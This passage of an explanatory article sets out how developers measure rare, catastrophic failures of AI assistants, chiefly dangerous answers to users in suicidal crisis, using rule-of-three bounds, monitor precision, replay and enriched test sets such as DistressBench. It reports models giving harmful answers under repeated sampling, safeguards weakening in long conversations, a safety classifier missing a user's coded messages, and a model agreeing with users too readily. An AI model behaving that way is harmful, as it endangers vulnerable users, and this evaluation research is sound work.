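# Evaluating AI Systems for Rare, Catastrophic Failures in Ordinary Traffic

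## Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it on a fixed set of questions. A grader (a person or another model) decides whether each answer is acceptable, and the developer reports the share that passed. This method is good at catching frequent mistakes but poor at catching failures that occur in a tiny share of conversations. Some of these rare failures do the most harm, such as a dangerous answer to a user who is thinking of suicide.

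One part of AI safety research tries to find and count rare, catastrophic failures. Many of its tools come from the statistics of rare events and from medicine, where doctors have long screened large populations for uncommon diseases. A single conversation can matter a great deal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

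### Prevalence and the conditional failure rate

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, the user is in acute crisis in 1 of every 2,000, and the model answers 2% of those crisis conversations dangerously. That makes 5,000 crisis conversations and 100 dangerous answers a day, or 1 dangerous answer in every 100,000 conversations. These numbers are invented, but they show why the problem is hard.

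Two rates produce the total. Prevalence, a term from epidemiology, is the share of all units (messages, conversations or users) in which a given situation or failure occurs. The prevalence of acute crisis in the example is 1 in 2,000 conversations. The conditional failure rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the model fails, here 2%. Multiplying them gives the overall failure rate:

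1/2,000 × 2/100 = 1/100,000

If the model also fails in other dangerous situations, its overall failure rate is found by multiplying each dangerous situation's prevalence by its conditional failure rate and adding the results.

These two rates are easy to confuse. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. A language model searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not. They found three in which a user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. Those three cases are 0.015% of all the conversations, but 0.38% of the risky ones, the roughly 790 that the language model must have flagged. Both rates are lower bounds because the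 language model may have missed cases.

### What a random test shows

A developer who wanted to check the invented assistant might draw 1,000 conversations at random and grade every answer. On average that sample contains half a crisis conversation, and about 61% of such samples contain none at all. The expected number of failures is 0.01. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

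so the model gets a perfect score 99 times out of 100. A much worse model would usually get one too. If the conditional failure rate were 20% instead of 2%, the assistant would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and a random test of 1,000 conversations would still come back clean about 90% of the time.

Real test sets are about this size, typically hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives two reasons why a test can miss a failure that later appears in use. The test questions may differ from what users ask. Even a test drawn from exactly the right traffic can miss the failure, because the model will face far more queries after release than during testing.

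In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. (In a footnote, they treat this as the probability of at least one harmful output in a day, but that probability is about 63%. The two are close only when both are small.) Within a week, at least one harmful output is almost certain.

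The same multiplication applies to people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the same share still held, it would amount to 1.8 million people a week.

### Why averages conceal the problem

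A larger random test would contain more failures, but an average score would still hide them. Suppose the invented assistant gives a poor answer, such as a clumsy recipe or a wrong date, in 5% of its ordinary conversations. A new version lowers this to 4.9% but raises the share of dangerous answers in crisis conversations from 2% to 20%. The first change improves the average by 0.1 percentage points, and the second worsens it by 0.009. The new version therefore scores better overall, even though it gives 900 more dangerous answers every day.

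Crisis conversations make up only 0.05% of the total, so failures in them barely change the average. The average also counts every failure equally, so a clumsy recipe weighs as much as a dangerous answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect for a different failure, in which a model consumes excessive computing resources. This behavior is rare under ordinary prompts and does not show up in average-case evaluation, but it is disproportionately costly when it happens.

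Developers also rely on averages when they train a model. They minimize its expected loss, which is roughly its average error over the training examples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that this leaves models susceptible to highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs, because errors on those inputs barely change the expected loss. If that is right, a developer who also tests on averages will tend to miss the same failures that training left in place.

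### Rare situations and rare answers

So far the failure has been rare because few users are in acute crisis, and the model handles some of those conversations badly. A failure can also be rare because of chance in the model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer many times and a dangerous one once. Suppose 100,000 users a day ask the invented assistant about the safe dose of a painkiller, and the model gets it dangerously wrong once in 1,000 tries. This again makes 100 failures a day. Any tester would think to include such a common question, but a tester who asks it once has a 99.9% chance of seeing a safe answer.

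Jones and colleagues define an input's elicitation probability as the probability that the model produces the failure when it answers that input once. The conditional failure rate is the average of these probabilities across all dangerous situations, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. The 2% in the running example could mean that 100 of the day's 5,000 crisis conversations always lead to a dangerous answer and the other 4,900 never do, or that every one of the 5,000 has an elicitation probability of 2%. In the first case, asking for more answers to the 4,900 will never reveal a failure, so the tester needs a wider range of situations. In the second, a single crisis conversation is enough if the model answers it many times. A hundred answers would include at least one dangerous one about 87% of the time.

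Angell and colleagues argue that existing safety tests focus on the range of inputs and take only one or a few answers to each. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models trained to refuse them, without using jailbreaks (tricks of wording that get around a model's refusals). When they took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, with the usual randomness switched on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The single-answer test did not distinguish it from Qwen2.5-7B, which also scored 1.6% on that test but gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the requests when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

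The 74% is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries, so the chance that any particular answer is harmful may be tiny. The figure also depends on the grader, another model that scored each answer for harm. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, that error alone would produce a false alarm on about 63% of requests. When harmful answers are this rare, even a small error rate in grading can produce more false alarms than true cases. The broad finding, that a single safe answer is weak evidence of safety, does not depend on the exact percentage.

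### True cases and flagged cases

Nobody can read 10 million conversations a day, so developers rely on automatic systems to pick out the ones that matter. Suppose that the invented assistant has a monitor, a system that reads live traffic and flags conversations for action or review. It flags 90% of the conversations in which the user is in acute crisis, and it also flags 1% of all the others. (These two percentages are invented as well.) One day of traffic then looks like this:

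| | Acute crisis | No acute crisis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 99,950 | 104,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,895,050 | 9,895,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The table gives three measures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that a grader or monitor catches, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 99,950 out of 9,995,000, or 1%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 4,500 out of 104,450, or about 4.3%.

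Even if a monitor catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, only about 1 in 23 of the conversations it flags will involve a user in acute crisis. Harmless conversations outnumber crises by almost 2,000 to one, so the monitor wrongly flags almost 100,000 of them while catching 4,500 of the 5,000 crises. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

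Precision therefore depends on prevalence. On a test set of 5,000 crisis conversations and 5,000 ordinary ones, the same monitor would flag 4,500 crisis conversations and 50 ordinary ones, for a precision of about 99%. Filling the set with hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble dangerous ones, would raise the false-positive rate and lower precision. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of the day's conversations correctly and miss every crisis.

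Precision is even lower if the monitor looks for dangerous answers instead of users in crisis, because there are only 100 dangerous answers a day. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the monitor would flag roughly 100,000 conversations and catch 90 of the dangerous answers, a precision below 0.1%.

### Three ways of measuring

According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developers have generally tested models before release both to stress them in situations that hardly ever occur and to learn which kinds of misbehavior to expect and how often. The paper argues that the usual tests remain crucial for stress-testing but provide little information about how often misbehavior will occur, because so many of their prompts are deliberately unrepresentative of what users might write. Once the model is in use, developers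 also need to know what it is doing at that moment. Different methods suit each of these needs.

To learn how a model behaves in dangerous situations, developers build an enriched test set, where dangerous cases are far more common than in real traffic. If the invented assistant's model answered 1,000 crisis conversations, it would fail about 20 times, compared with 0.01 times in 1,000 random ones. Twenty failures are enough to compare two models or to study what the failures have in common. The failure rate on such a set does not apply to ordinary use, particularly when its makers have picked the hardest cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports scores on conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had not answered them ideally, since its older tests had become too easy to show further progress. OpenAI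 warns in the document that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Stamatis and colleagues likewise found far higher failure rates on published test sets for suicide and self-injury than in Ash's real conversations, although the comparison is loose because they tested the conversational model without the separate safety classifier that protects users of the live product.

Developers can estimate how often failures occur by sampling ordinary traffic. Once the model is in use, they can grade a plain random sample. Before release, they can use replay, in which they take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer and let the new model answer instead. Because the conversations arrive in their natural proportions, the share of bad answers is an estimate of the overall failure rate, and developers don't need to know the prevalence or the conditional failure rate separately.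 Rare failures require very large samples, however. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its own replay experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers can get more from a grading budget with weighted sampling, in which they draw suspicious conversations more often than others and then weight each result so that the estimate holds for all traffic.

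To help a user during a crisis, a developer needs a monitor on live traffic, because neither method can trigger a response while the conversation is still going on. Ash's monitor has two stages. A fast classifier, tuned for high sensitivity, flags user messages that might indicate risk, and a slower language model, tuned for precision, checks them. If the second stage confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the conversational model has written. A monitor can also alert the developer that something has changed since the tests. But the number of flags is a poor measure of the number of failures, because it includes many harmless conversations and leaves out any failures the monitor didn't recognize.

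## Deciding what to count and how large a sample is needed

Before sampling any conversations, a developer has to write down what counts as a failure, choose the unit to count in, and set the highest failure rate it will tolerate. These choices determine the required sample size, and changing any one of them can change the sample size tenfold.

### Defining the failure

"A dangerous answer to a user in crisis" is too vague to grade. An answer might offer sympathy but no crisis line, or give a crisis line number and then answer a question the model should have declined. Graders who treat such cases differently will report different failure rates for the same model. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit.

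OpenAI writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and of ideal and undesired answers. Even so, the clinicians who rated its models' answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. This much disagreement matters when the failure rate is low. If raters read the definition more strictly and counted another 2% of the invented assistant's crisis answers as failures, the count would double from 100 to 200 a day without any change in the model.

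The definition should also separate kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. The paper shows that records which note a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An assistant can similarly fail by answering a person in crisis dangerously or by treating a novelist's question about a character as an emergency, and a log that does not distinguish them is a poor basis for a claim about either.

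### Choosing the unit

The same failures produce very different rates depending on the unit. Suppose that each of the invented assistant's conversations contains ten messages from the model, and that 14 million people use it each week, with five conversations apiece. Suppose also that every failure is a single message and affects a different person, and that the same 14 million people stay all year. (All of these numbers are invented too.)

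| Unit | Number of units | Failures | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model message | 100 million a day | 100 a day | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversation | 10 million a day | 100 a day | 1 in 100,000 |
| User, over a week | 14 million | 700 | 1 in 20,000 |
| User, over a year | 14 million | 36,500 | about 1 in 380 |

Real figures also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. Its figures for suicide are harder to compare because the estimate of 0.15% of weekly users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the estimate of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent.

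The best unit depends on how the harm occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For a user in crisis, there are good reasons to count conversations instead of messages. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages, and a grader who reads each message alone may miss them. OpenAI has also found that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. A rate per message counts that late failure as one bad message among many safe ones. For a harm that builds up over many conversations, such as emotional reliance,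 a rate per user over a week or longer makes more sense.

The developer has to express a result and a target in the same unit before comparing them. Butler and Finelli do this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the software processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 on each flight, so its tolerable failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

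### Setting the highest tolerable rate

A failure rate means little without the harm that each failure does and the volume of traffic. The three are related as follows:

highest tolerable rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ (harms per failure × conversations per year)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the invented assistant's dangerous answers contributes to a death or serious injury, and that its developer will accept at most one such harm a year. The assistant can then give at most 1,000 dangerous answers a year. It handles 3.65 billion conversations a year, so the highest tolerable rate is one dangerous answer in 3.65 million conversations. The actual rate of 1 in 100,000 is more than 36 times that. If traffic doubled, the tolerable rate would halve.

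Critical systems in civil aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this requirement leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they do not consider the requirement unreasonable.

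The tolerable number of harms depends partly on the alternative, and statistics can't determine it. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The number of harms per failure is also hard to estimate for a chatbot, since the developer rarely learns what a user did after the conversation ended. A cautious developer would try several values and see how much the tolerable failure rate changes.

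### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a developer grades *n* conversations drawn at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent of each other, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the developer rules out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

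(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is well established in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was planned using a calculation that 1,250 patients without a liver problem would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

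In the invented example, 300,000 clean conversations show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, or 100 dangerous answers a day. A clean test of 1,000 conversations shows only that the rate is below 0.3%, or 30,000 dangerous answers a day. These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% confidence means that a model whose rate was exactly at the bound would produce at least one dangerous answer, and so fail the test, 95% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

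A model can fail the test even if its failure rate is below the maximum. A model that fails once in 200,000 conversations, half the maximum rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 conversations without a failure. At 1 in 1,000,000, the chance is 74%. A developer can instead plan a larger test that allows a few failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 conversations if the test allows one failure, and about 630,000 if it allows two. The developer should set the sample size and the number of allowed failures in advance, because extending a test after each failure until the result looks acceptable lowers the real confidence below 95%.

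The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the grader detects failures. When a treatment is reported to have no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the grader catches only 60% of dangerous answers, 300,000 apparently clean conversations provide as much evidence as 180,000 checked by a grader that misses nothing, and the bound rises to 1 in 60,000.

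Most of this grading effort goes to conversations that could not have contained the failure. Only about 150 of the 300,000 conversations would involve a user in acute crisis. Applying the rule of three to those 150 alone gives an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate in such conversations, and multiplying by their prevalence of 1 in 2,000 gives an overall bound of 1 in 100,000 again. If the developer already knows the prevalence, grading the other 299,850 conversations adds almost no information.

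### Seeing enough failures to measure them

A sample with no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer needs to see some failures to estimate the rate or study what goes wrong. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a failure, a sample of a million will contain ten failures on average, but it will contain fewer than ten almost half the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, the developer needs about 1.57 million conversations, which would contain 15.7 failures on average.

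Ten failures still give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed rate to nearly twice that rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars from the RAND Corporation, use a simple formula for the number of failures needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence:

number of failures = (1.96/δ)²

A margin of 20% requires 96 failures. The hypothetical assistant would produce that many in 9.6 million conversations, almost a full day of traffic, and a person or an automated grader would have to grade every conversation.

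### Failures that nobody has defined yet

A new model may also misbehave in ways that no existing definition covers. Williams and colleagues worked out how common such a behavior would have to be for them to detect it. They registered the method before examining traffic from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They predicted that ChatGPT traffic after the release would contain no new type of misaligned behavior at or above a certain rate.

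They assumed that their audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance of missing something and assumed that there were at most ten new types, so each type received a tenth of the error budget, or 0.5%. Even if all ten existed, the chance that at least one would occur too few times could not exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, which is 5%. The detection threshold θ is then the lowest rate for which

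Pr[Binomial(*N*, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

where *N* is the number of conversations and the left side is the probability that a type with rate θ occurs fewer than ten times. That probability falls to 0.5% when the expected number of occurrences is about 20. With roughly 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 in 100,000. Had they been looking for one new type instead of up to ten, the same sample would have given a threshold of about 2.2 in 100,000.

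The audit found no new type. This supports the prediction only if the audit finds every type that occurs ten times. Williams and colleagues describe their evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited because it rests on one fairly common behavior. If the audit recognized only half of all occurrences and needed to recognize ten to identify a new type, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000.

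Even with a perfect audit, the threshold is high for a product with heavy traffic, because a new type of failure with a rate just below 2.9 in 100,000 could occur almost 290 times a day in the invented assistant. The dangerous crisis answers in the running example, which occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, would appear seven times on average in a sample of 700,000 and would have about a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times.

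### Repeated conversations by one user

All of these calculations treat each conversation as an independent trial. Salako and Muhammad caution that successive decisions by the same system are at best approximately independent. People in crisis may return to an assistant several times in a week, and if the model mishandles one of those conversations, it is more likely to mishandle the others. The developer therefore learns less from ten conversations with one such person than from ten conversations with ten different people.

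The loss depends on how many conversations come from each user, *m*, and on the correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome provides no information about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that a user's conversations either all fail or all succeed. Each conversation contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the user's number of failures. Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The total is

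*mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose the 300,000 clean conversations came from 30,000 users with ten conversations each, and the correlation was 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, leaving an effective sample of about 81,000 and an upper bound of 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. With a correlation of 1, the developer would have only 30,000 independent observations and a bound of 1 in 10,000. (The adjustment is approximate for a sample with no failures.)

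The problem is worst when a developer recruits a small group of volunteers or selects users and then reads everything they wrote. Asking a model to answer each of 30,000 conversations ten times creates similar clusters. Clustering matters much less in a simple random sample from heavy traffic. If the developer drew 300,000 conversations from the invented assistant's 70 million in a week, fewer than 2% would share a user with another conversation in the sample. Taking one conversation per user removes the overlap, but it underrepresents heavy users, who may also be at greatest risk. To estimate the rate per conversation, the developer would have to weight each result by how many conversations that user had.

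### Where sampling stops

To show that the invented assistant gives fewer than one dangerous answer a year, the developer would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 3.65 billion conversations. By the rule of three, this takes about 11 billion trials without a failure, or three years of traffic. At any traffic volume, showing that failures happen less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without a failure. Few developers keep a model unchanged for three years, which is partly why methods that extrapolate beyond the sample exist.

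Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years before it failed once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. They also considered repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one program, they estimated that it would take 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target.

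In the same year, 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone who began with no knowledge of a program's failure rate should expect after watching it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. In their model, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For the invented assistant, the formula implies that after 300,000 clean conversations there is an even chance of a failure within the next 300,000, which the assistant would handle in about 43 minutes.

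A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has met its target in all *n* past projects, and the observer had no prior view of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the next project's chance of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose last eight models all met their safety target could claim only a 90% chance for the ninth, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

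Butler and Finelli noted that testing can sometimes confirm a reliability target when a system receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system with the same target received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.32 years. They thought this estimate was optimistic, since slow systems usually need longer for each input and someone must check every output. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

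About 20 years after first making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They objected to being cited as having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made much larger tests feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. This description fits language models well, since a developer can run many copies in parallel and the oracle is the grader. Over 11 billion conversations, even a grader with a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce 11,000 false alarms.

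### Test miles for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test-driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish safety through test-driving alone before they release the cars.

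In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, one participant asked why the study assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) defended the study as a straightforward inference about a system that does not change and is always used in the same way. Both points are sound. A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner but would not reduce the number required, and a company with 100,000 cars on the road has in effect already released them.

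Experience since then partly supports both sides. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. Waymo covered that distance, which once looked unattainable, by carrying the public. The distance doesn't settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, who would cause only about three deaths over it at the 2013 rate. The calculation also requires 275 million miles without a death, all driven by an unchanged system. More common outcomes could be measured much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

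Another reply to Kalra and Paddock is that a company knows something about its cars before they reach the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines that knowledge with the test results, using the least favorable assumptions the prior knowledge allows. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as humans. If it is only 10% confident beforehand, it needs 476 million.

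The difference depends on how far the test must raise the odds. Moving from 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) only requires roughly doubling them, while moving from 10% (1 to 9) to 95% requires multiplying them by 171. For the invented assistant, a developer who starts at 90% would need about 75,000 clean conversations to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, and one who starts at 10% would need about 520,000. The smaller sample is justified only if the developer has good reasons for the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car company might get that confidence from simple backup systems that engineers can verify separately, but they note that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance.

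Software updates weaken the evidence further. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven the necessary 69 million miles and then updates its software. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more, over twice the original test. Salako and Muhammad describe one response, a staged release that limits the risk at first and expands as the system builds a record of safe operation.

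## Building a test set rich in dangerous cases

An enriched test set requires grading far fewer harmless conversations than a random sample does. If the invented assistant's model fails in 20 of 1,000 crisis conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its conditional failure rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A random sample would need about 2 million conversations to include 1,000 crisis conversations.

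Medical researchers face the same problem when few patients have the disease they are testing for. In *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, Holtman, Berger and colleagues give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut symptoms. A study of 6,146 such children would include only about 61 with the disease. If a test detected 49 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 90%.

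The interval for the assistant assumes that the 1,000 cases are a random sample of the crises in real traffic. In practice somebody chose or wrote them, and those choices determine what the score measures.

### Mapping the dangers

The developer first lists the situations the set should contain and decides how many cases each one gets. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test set from the company Scale AI, contains 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. They cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and eating disorders, with between 20 and 41 conversations for each kind. The researchers also recorded the user's age group, how explicit the harmful intent was, and whether the user was contemplating harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering.

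Spreading the cases this evenly gives every situation more than one or two cases, but the mix in the set does not reflect the mix in traffic. The results for any one situation are also imprecise. By the rule of three, a model that safely handles all 30 cases of one kind could still fail in almost 10% of such cases.

The developer also needs to list the ways an answer can fail. When Rein and colleagues tested 25 models, clinicians approved about ten specific things that a good answer should do in each conversation, and a panel of three language models checked the answers against them. This showed a failure that a simple count of refusals would miss. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one of the crisis services or safety steps the clinicians had specified. In a sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% of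 the answers did offer some route to human help. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that only looked for refusals would have passed those empty answers.

### Where the cases come from

Real conversations contain language that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who had invented a code of shapes, symbols and colors, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages, although the conversational model decoded them and offered crisis resources. But real conversations are private, and developers can collect only those that a detector has already flagged or a user has already reported.

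Experts can write cases that have not yet appeared in traffic. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote all the user messages in *DistressBench* and were told to imitate the broken syntax and everyday wording of people in distress. A language model drafted most of the grading criteria from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of those drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. The amount of expert work required limits the size of a test set, and the messages are still simulated. Rein and colleagues do not claim that *DistressBench* scores correlate with real-world harm.

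A third source is a language model that plays the user. According to the system card for the 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages. One group of tests, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 such scenarios with ten conversations each. Conversations from the same scenario tend to be similar, so the 160 provide less information than 160 unrelated conversations would.

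Generated cases are cheap enough to produce in very large numbers. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a test with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several developers. Simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable, so Transluce drew on information about how people really use ChatGPT and Claude. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the labs scanned a week of chats and passed on anonymized patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

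### Indirect and long conversations

A test set containing only open statements of suicidal intent would miss many of the hardest cases. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations with adolescents who varied in how much they disclosed and whether they accepted help. Telling the chatbots to take account of teenage users cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Indirect cases may also be harder to grade. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that a model grader agreed more closely with clinicians when the simulated user was at imminent risk or disclosed a lot, although the paper advises caution about results for such subgroups.

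Longer conversations are generally harder as well. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported how often three of its models responded appropriately on three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
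| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback and asked each model to continue from the middle. The model treats the earlier answers as its own, including any bad ones, which makes it harder to change course. Opus 4.1's failure rate is 2.8%, 44% or 64%, depending on the test. Anthropic says the 64% figure does not measure how a model would handle a conversation from the start.

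Models in *DistressBench* met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-message cases and 68.5% in longer ones, most of which had three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the models got worse as the conversation went on, because the longer cases might be harder or have stricter criteria. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often that the model had gone along with the user too readily.

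### Harmless cases that look dangerous

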